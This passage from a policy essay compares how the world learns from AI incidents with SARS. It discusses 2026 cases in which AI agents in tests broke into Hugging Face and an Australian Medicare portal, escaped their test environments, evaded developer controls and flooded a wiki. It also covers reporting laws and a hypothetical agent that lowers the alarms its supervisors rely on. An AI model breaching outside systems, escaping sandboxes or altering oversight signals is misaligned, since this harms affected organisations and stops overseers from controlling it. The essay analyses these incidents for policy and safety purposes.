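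OpenAI chose to wait the next 29 days. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He said it had since learned that it was better to inform them even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The wish to be certain was understandable, but in the meantime other intruders could have found the flaw in the portal, which its owner did not know about.

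The email came 83 days after the breach. China happened to take almost as long, 87 days, to notify WHO about SARS. The stakes were far higher with SARS, and OpenAI did not know about the breach for most of the 83 days, but in both cases the people at risk depended on someone else to tell them.

Dependence on developers for evidence may be a lasting problem with AI incidents. A new disease fills hospitals wherever it arrives, so even a secretive government cannot hide it for long, but an organisation may never notice that an AI agent has copied some of its files. Hugging Face did notice, and the incident became public within days. In most of the other cases, the developer or its contractor held the only useful evidence.

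The Australian government added to OpenAI's delay by taking another nine days to get the warning to the officials responsible for AI and cybersecurity. If OpenAI had written to those officials directly, it would have avoided much of that added delay, but a public inbox that staff checked once a day was a weak point for warnings from any sender.

### What governments did

Most governments were watching these events from outside, as Western ones had watched SARS. Passing on the news was easy compared with changing the rules. On 31 July, for example, Thailand's computer emergency team used a bulletin, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), to tell Thai readers that the July incident had affected more outside services than OpenAI had first reported.

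Australia was in this position until September. In December 2025 its government had dropped a plan for mandatory controls on high-risk AI and chosen to rely on existing laws, with a new AI Safety Institute that could advise but not enforce, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. Australian media covered the Hugging Face break-in in July, but the government did not announce its big change of course until 10 November, less than seven weeks after it revealed a breach of its own.

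Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes Australia's plan for a new regulator that could impose heavy penalties on companies that broke mandatory safety rules, refused independent checks of their models, or failed to report cyber incidents quickly. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies, but several only ask officials to "consider" measures, including mandatory reporting, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays the Guardian. The government plans to bring its bill to parliament in 2027.

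Albanese called the direct consequences of the breach minor, but Australia still acted once it was affected itself, as South Korea did after MERS. The government may have been moving towards new rules anyway, since Information Age describes the breach as giving it "more fuel" for legislation.

The European Commission acted before any European government had reported a similar breach. In late August it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests were its first regulatory move under the EU's AI Act. Companies cannot simply ignore them, because since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor,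 2026).

Some of this was probably learning from the American incidents, but legislators had created the powers in 2024, and the date they took effect had nothing to do with Hugging Face. The requests also covered copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which suggests that officials had prepared at least some of the questions beforehand. The incidents may have affected the timing and the questions about security. Europe could respond quickly because it already had a body whose job was to respond, much as the United States had a drug reviewer in place before anyone knew that thalidomide caused birth defects.

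It was still unclear whether such a body had adequate powers. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer on Ireland's AI advisory council, argued that the Act is not enough to regulate the most advanced models after recent progress, particularly in cybersecurity (quoted in MLex, 2026).

US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in August to ask about their security (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). President Trump rejected the idea of new limits on AI. But on 25 September, after his summit with President Xi, the United States announced a wider dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

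Such a channel could be valuable, because Chinese developers have accidents too. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* names Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, among those that have reported incidents months late. But officials can pass on only what they know, and in mid-September OpenAI was still working on proposals for how to report safety incidents to the US government.

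### Who has to report

Several places now require developers to report at least some incidents, or soon will. The table lists these requirements alongside two voluntary arrangements: a common reporting format that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published in 2025, and OpenAI's own policy.

| | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Who else sees the report |
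|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** (enforceable since August 2026) | Developers of the most advanced models | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Confidential; no routine sharing with other countries or firms |
| **California** (since January 2026) | Developers of the most advanced models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027; the state may pass reports to other American authorities |
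| **New York** (from January 2027) | Large developers of such models | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yearly reports from the office |
| **Australia** (planned) | AI companies | The government | Not yet set | Not yet settled |
| **OECD format** | Nobody has to | Any authority that adopts it | No deadline | Meant to make reports comparable between countries |
| **OpenAI's policy** (since September 2026) | OpenAI | The public | 6 or 12 working days; no deadline for complex cases | Everyone |

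The definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines. California's law covers deaths and injuries that follow the theft of a model or a developer's loss of control over it. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer to evade its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Medicare breach injured nobody and probably falls outside this definition. Lawyers could argue over whether the law covers the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents evaded OpenAI's controls during a test.

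The EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to health, property or the environment and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The voluntary code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category closer to the events of 2026. The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed the code, although Meta refused in 2025.

None of these AI laws requires a developer to tell its competitors about an incident, or to tell a foreign government that an agent has entered that government's computers. If OpenAI had judged the Medicare breach serious enough to report in Brussels, European officials could have known about it before Australian ones did. The laws have companies report to several separate regulators but do little to connect those regulators to each other. The International Health Regulations of 2005 closed a similar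 gap for diseases.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting, and acknowledged that notification was still at their discretion, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. Under OpenAI's policy for using that discretion, employees can flag suspected cases, and investigators sort cases into three groups. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six working days and those needing a little more work within 12. Complex cases have no timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

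The Hugging Face break-in would have counted as complex, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). So the policy is strictest about the cases that other organisations can most easily wait to hear about. One reason for this is that premature details could help attackers or turn out to be wrong. A short early notice to those affected, followed by a full report, would solve most of that problem, and Kwon told the Australians he now favoured roughly this approach.

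Reporting rules also need to account for how long it takes to find incidents. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, and it was spending over $500,000 a day using AI models to search its records for more. California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline both start when a company discovers an incident, which gives companies no reason to search.

### What incident databases miss

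Incident databases are meant to get lessons to people nobody has thought to warn. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, is the best known. Sean McGregor, who led it, wrote in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021) that the idea came partly from aviation.

The OECD runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents from news reports, but its summaries can omit details that other developers need. Its entries *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) and *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) are separate, with short summaries written by AI. Both summaries mention an error in the test setup, but neither names Irregular, the contractor in both cases. A developer reading them would learn that two companies had made a mistake but could easily miss that they shared a contractor,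 which was the most useful fact for anyone else who used Irregular.

The monitor also depends on news reports. It could not have listed Google's break-ins in August, because Google had not confirmed them and no newspaper had reported them. Counts from such databases therefore partly reflect how open companies are, and a developer can look more dangerous simply because it publishes more.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that public information is rarely enough to explain why an agent caused harm. The paper divides the causes into features of the system, the circumstances it worked in, and errors in how it understood its task. Investigators need the agent's activity logs, documents about the system, and details of the tools it used. The break-ins by Anthropic's models involved all three kinds of cause. The models ran without the safeguards of the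 public versions, the test environment had an open connection, and the models treated real companies as part of the exercise. Outsiders know this only because Anthropic chose to describe its records.

### Who investigates

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. They published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

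Much of what other developers needed to know concerned events outside that week. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the behaviour behind the break-in had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this about itself. But a company most needs an outside judge on why it ignored its own near misses, and the public has mainly OpenAI's account of that.

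Independent researchers led by the Nightingale Collective uncovered another case. They found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Those rules became the policy it published 11 days later. The agents had left traces on a public website, so the researchers could investigate in a way that would not have been possible with the Medicare portal.

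AI has no equivalent of aviation's rule that the country where a crash happens leads the inquiry. Australia's agencies investigated the Medicare breach themselves, but by 10 November the government had published only their recommendations. Albanese suggested that national security prevented it from releasing the full report. Other governments with old statistics portals can therefore read the recommendations, but not the full findings on what went wrong.

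## What a serious AI incident in one place would teach the rest

The history of SARS suggests an argument about AI:

1. A first serious AI incident may strike only one country or sector.
2. The countries and sectors it misses will tend to discount it.
3. A later incident may be larger and reach them too.
4. The first incident may therefore protect only those it hurts.

An incident can stay in one place, as the Medicare breach did. But OpenAI has had to notify organisations around the world, so one company's agents can also reach many countries.

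The evidence from SARS supports the claim about discounting well, but the evidence from AI is mixed. Anthropic reacted to a rival's accident within two days, whereas Australia's government changed course only after a breach of its own. Experts disagreed about what the Hugging Face break-in meant. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes David Krueger, founder of the campaign group Evitable, who accused OpenAI of putting his life at risk. It also quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who objected to calling the agents "rogue" when they were pursuing a task people had set them. Khlaaf may be right about the cause, but a bank that uses similar agents still has the same reason to check what they can access.

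A later incident may be larger, but this is mostly a forecast. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the hacks of 2026 "early warning shots" and said that incidents in the next couple of years could be major (The Indian Express, *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’*, 2026). The history of disease doesn't show that the second disaster is usually worse, since MERS killed about as many people as SARS and swine flu was mild. The better reason for concern is that companies keep giving more work to increasingly capable agents.

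Canada's experience qualifies this conclusion. Canada suffered from SARS and then let its defences decline, which suggests that even the people an incident hurts are protected afterwards only while they maintain the defences they built in response.

### A warning about fridges

Europe had a small test of this argument in autumn 2026, though it did not involve AI. On 12 October hackers took over refrigeration controllers in shops, mainly in France, and spoiled the food. *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026) reports around 700 victims. France's cybersecurity agency published an alert the same day. Three weeks later a similar attack hit at least nine other countries, according to *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

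The attackers exploited default passwords and old software on fridge controllers connected directly to the internet. Security officials and experts quoted in The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) saw no evidence that AI was involved. Shops in the other countries had the same equipment, and the fault was publicly known, so they had little reason to think they were safe.

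Many people took the warning seriously. A Finnish official told AFP that he had expected the attacks to spread beyond France. According to Khaleej Times' *Fridge cyberattack hits supermarkets across Europe forcing food disposal* (2026), Sabcobel, a Belgian refrigeration group, began securing its installations after the October attack, but about 10% were still not fixed, including some in the shops hit in November. The second wave seems to have hit far fewer shops than the first. Repairs may explain that, or the attackers may have found fewer targets. Sabcobel, at least, believed the warning but did not finish the work in time.

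### Hypothetical case: one country's payments fail

Suppose all the large banks in one country use AI agents, built on the same model, to screen instant payments for fraud. The agents can freeze accounts, and each bank's agents can see which accounts the others have frozen. On payday, after a routine update, they mistake ordinary salary payments for fraud. Each freeze at one bank makes the other banks' agents more likely to freeze accounts, and within an hour they have frozen four million. The banks have scrapped their old screening software, so staff cannot switch off the agents without stopping payments altogether, and people cannot pay for food for three days.

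A neighbouring country has similar banks but uses another developer's model. The lesson for it is that banks need a way to keep paying people with the agents switched off. It could lose that lesson at any of the six steps:

| Step | Likely excuse | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** (by the struck country) | Details would help criminals and the developer's rivals | Publish the sequence of events; give technical details to foreign regulators in confidence |
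| **Judgement of relevance** | Their rules were lax, and we use another model | Ask whether either difference would have kept payments running, then test it |
| **Recording** | Our plan for computer failures covers this | Find the page that tells staff what to do when several banks' agents fail together |
| **Assignment to an owner** | It is the banks' job, or the supplier's | Give one body the duty and the money |
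| **Upkeep** | That model has been retired | Test the fallback whenever a bank changes its model |
| **Use** | Our figures don't look as bad as theirs did | Agree in advance how many frozen accounts trigger the fallback |

The excuse about foreign regulation would be the hardest to dismiss, because it might be true. Suppose the neighbour requires a person to approve every freeze. A thousand reviewers would need almost three days to check four million accounts at one minute each. The rule would therefore lead to a different failure, because either the reviewers would approve freezes without looking or a real fraud would go unchecked in the meantime.

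Testing each bank separately would not help much either, because the fault lies in how the agents react to each other. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wants regulators to learn from incidents and near misses, and to start with rigorous testing before turning to regulation, according to The National's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026). But in this case regulators would have to test several banks' agents together, and competing banks might agree to that only if a rule required it.

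### Hypothetical case: hospitals suffer while banks and power companies watch

The essay *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes a scenario in which an AI system that runs intensive-care machines causes several thousand deaths. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has stopped paying attention.

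A less dramatic fault would be even harder to notice. Suppose that 60 hospitals use an agent to reduce false alarms in intensive care, and that it does this partly by raising the thresholds at which alarms sound. Nurses then reach some patients too late. Each hospital normally has about ten intensive-care deaths a month and now has 12. Chance often moves that figure by about three, so no hospital notices anything odd. But the 60 hospitals together now have 720 deaths a month instead of 600, and chance would usually move that total by only about 25.

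Disclosure would therefore require someone to combine the hospitals' figures. Each hospital could refuse to share its own, citing patient privacy or legal advice, though an investigator would need only monthly totals to see the pattern.

Banks and power companies would then say that this happened in another sector, under medical rules, to people who were already very ill. The answer is to describe the fault without medical terms: an agent could change the warnings that people used to supervise it. A power company whose agent sorts control-room alarms, or a bank whose agent sorts fraud alerts, could check for the same fault in an afternoon.

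They might never see that description, because a health regulator would probably record the lesson in a notice about medical devices. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, proposes a common format listing the agent's task, the limit it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it, and the effects. A power engineer could use such a record without knowing how a ventilator works.

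The energy regulator could still object that hospital incidents are outside its remit, as Public Health England said of enforcing quarantine. One office would need the power to question every regulator about such incidents and require a reply. Each company would also need a second alarm that the AI agent could not alter, and someone to test it every year. After five years without an incident, a finance director would reasonably question the expense.

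The lesson would also be awkward to apply, because the sign of danger is that nothing seems to be happening. An operator with a quiet screen would assume the night was going well. Checking the original readings at fixed times would help, since the checks wouldn't depend on anyone feeling worried.

### Where the comparison with SARS fails

In some ways AI should be easier to learn about than a disease. A few developers supply advanced models to customers around the world, and a developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct it for everyone at once, which no government could do with a virus. A bank will also find it harder to say "it cannot happen here" when it rents the same model as the bank that failed.

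But a developer cannot correct copies that other people run on their own machines. Most of the hacked Danfoss fridge controllers were older products that no longer received updates. The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit* reports Anthropic's warning that small AI models may be only months away from copying themselves from device to device. No one could switch off every copy of such a worm from one place, so central correction would fail in the kind of incident that spreads most widely.

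Shared models also make a first incident less likely to stay in one place. If the payments fault came from a model that banks used in 20 countries, payments might fail in all 20 on the same payday, before any of those countries could learn from another's failure.

Lessons about AI may also go out of date sooner. The essay *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that developers retrain and replace models frequently, so a finding about how one model behaves may be useless a year later. Lessons about alarms or fallbacks can remain useful through many changes of model, as contact tracing remained useful after SARS.

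Developers also cannot always explain what went wrong. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for a halt to advanced AI, compares them unfavourably with NASA. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaking cooling pipe and redesigned the spacecraft. AI companies mostly retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. The criticism is fair when the cause lies inside the model, but several of the 2026 break-ins also had an ordinary cause, an internet connection that should have been closed.

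Governments may reveal even less than companies. On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had been "AI-enabled". He did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself (Martin, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, 2026). Canada made a similar claim about its own networks the same day, and neither government had shown its evidence, according to KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026). These statements could alarm other countries but gave them little information about what to fix.

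Rivalry may be a bigger obstacle than secrecy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model of an AI race to argue that a limited disaster would not slow the competitors. In simplified form, suppose that a developer gains V if it wins with a safe system and nothing if it comes second, and that everyone loses D if the winner's system causes a disaster. Let p be the chance that its own system is safe and q the chance that its rival's is. Winning instead of losing is then worth

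pV + (p − q)D

A frightening incident raises everyone's estimate of the damage an AI disaster would do. But a developer that thinks its own system and its rival's are equally safe expects the same damage whoever wins the race, so the higher estimate doesn't change its incentive to win. A developer that trusts its own system more has an even stronger reason to win. The paper concludes that an incident helps only if it leads governments to change the rewards, for example by making developers liable for harm.

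The model is useful because it shows how a sincere fear of disaster could speed up a race. But it assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, which may not be true of companies that sell similar products. Anthropic did stop its hacking tests after OpenAI's accident, though a short pause in testing harmed it much less than losing a race would.

### The debate about warning shots

People who work on AI policy use the term "warning shot" for a limited disaster that reveals a larger danger, and many expect governments to act only after one. Cuthbertson's *It's going to take a catastrophic event* cites the technology researcher Mario Herger, who wrote in 2021 that AI safety would become a priority only when an attack caused an AI to kill thousands of people or steal hundreds of billions of euros.

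Nuclear accidents offer some support for the hope that a visible AI incident would prompt governments everywhere to act. Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments had agreed two treaties, one on early warning and one on mutual assistance. Fallout had crossed many borders, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed to draft the texts. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 was confined to the United States and led to no treaty, although regulators abroad learned from the accident and improved operator training and emergency planning.

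The incidents of 2026 also prompted governments to act. Інше ТВ's *Бунт алгоритмів* (2026), a Ukrainian article, claims that September and October brought as many new AI laws, bills and lawsuits as several earlier years. Its examples weaken the claim, because many concern faked voices and faces or children's use of chatbots, which have little to do with agents breaking into computers. Some of those measures would probably have come without the incidents.

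Others think governments could act without any disaster. The essay *Warning shots* points out that governments recognised the danger of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, and argues that politicians will take AI seriously once they see that it threatens their own lives. But governments that understood the power of nuclear weapons raced to build them, and the American and Soviet proposals for disarmament after the war failed.

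*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which favours halting the development of more advanced AI, lists what an incident would need to produce a useful response. It must happen early enough, make a strong and sudden impression, and surprise people. People must also blame AI, turn against its further development, and have a workable policy ready. The essay compares two cyberattacks. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, and few people outside the security world remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, never touched the pipeline's controls but led to queues at petrol stations and drew in the White House. Likewise, three days without payments would probably get more attention abroad than a slow rise in hospital deaths, even if the deaths mattered far more.

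Attention might still lead to the wrong response. After an AI-assisted attack, companies could argue that everyone needs more AI for defence. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example of leaders using a shock to do what they already wanted. The writer Gwern, quoted in the discussion of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People can disagree about whether the same incident was a narrow escape or proof that the danger was exaggerated. British officials took the mild swine flu pandemic as proof of exaggeration.

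Spared countries may also overreact. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor of AI, warned that one disaster could destroy interest in AI the way the Hindenburg fire destroyed interest in airships (Landymore, Futurism). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that nuclear accidents fuelled successful anti-nuclear movements well beyond the countries where the accidents happened. Italians voted against nuclear power the year after Chernobyl, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. People still dispute whether Italy overreacted, but its response shows that distance does not always make people complacent. Countries would do just as badly to hurriedly copy a rule that suited only the payment system that had failed, as some of Chile's neighbours copied its pensions.

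*If Anyone Builds It* argues that waiting for an incident is a mistake, because a clear warning may never come and the evidence is already good enough to act on. The history of SARS supports the advice against waiting, whatever one thinks about halting AI, since even a clear warning changed little in Britain. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues more narrowly that people should decide in advance how to respond, since the response could turn out well or badly. They can do this without hoping for a disaster or delaying other precautions.

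### What spared countries and sectors could do

Governments could begin by requiring their regulators to respond publicly to serious foreign incidents. Each regulator would have 90 days, the deadline aviation uses for safety recommendations, to state whether the same failure could happen at home, which local difference would prevent it, and what the regulator itself would change. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 48 AI incidents that had drawn an official response, but it counted only responses from organisations allegedly responsible for the AI involved. The requirement would add responses from regulators in countries where the incident did not happen.

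The main drawback of such a duty is that it would take up scarce experts' time, so governments would need a threshold for when it applies. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests one set of criteria on ten incidents, and varies details such as the number of countries affected to see when the classification changes. The threshold here should not require a high number of affected countries, because that would exclude incidents that had struck only one. Officials could also meet the duty with an empty assurance, like the one about Britain's missing SARS plan. Regulators should therefore have to publish a test result or the relevant page of a plan, or show it to a parliamentary committee if publication would help attackers.

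Each change that a regulator promises also needs a named owner, a budget and a deadline. This costs money every year and can still fail, as the board set up after Exercise Cygnus did. A minister who had to explain each missed deadline to parliament would have more reason to keep such a board going. For AI, the owner should also review the lesson whenever a company replaces the model, and drop it if it no longer applies, so that staff don't spend their time guarding against faults in systems that nobody uses.

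Joint investigations would help other countries and sectors learn what happened and judge whether it is relevant to them. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and that the agency coordinate any containment. The country where the incident happened could then invite investigators from other countries and sectors, as countries do after air accidents. A power engineer who helped examine the hospital agent would notice things that a health regulator had no reason to record.

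A joint inquiry would require the country where the incident happened to expose its mistakes to foreigners, and the developer to show them its records. Rival governments may refuse, and the model may be replaced before the inquiry ends. Agreement among experts from several countries is also no guarantee, as the 737 MAX case showed.

Finally, countries could rehearse each other's incidents. The neighbour in the payments case could ask its banks to switch off their agents for an hour on a quiet Sunday and see whether payments continued. Some payments would probably fail, and banks would have to pay for the fallback and for staff who could run it. Britain's experience in November suggests that rehearsal helps. Burnham said officials had followed a "well-rehearsed plan" when they took the benefits department's services offline, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*,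 and the department kept paying pensions and benefits. But the plan worked less well for restoring its online services, which were still down several days later.

An exercise copied too closely from a foreign case prepares people only for that case. Organisers could change the AI model, move the fault to another sector, or let the first response fail, which did not happen in Exercise Alice.
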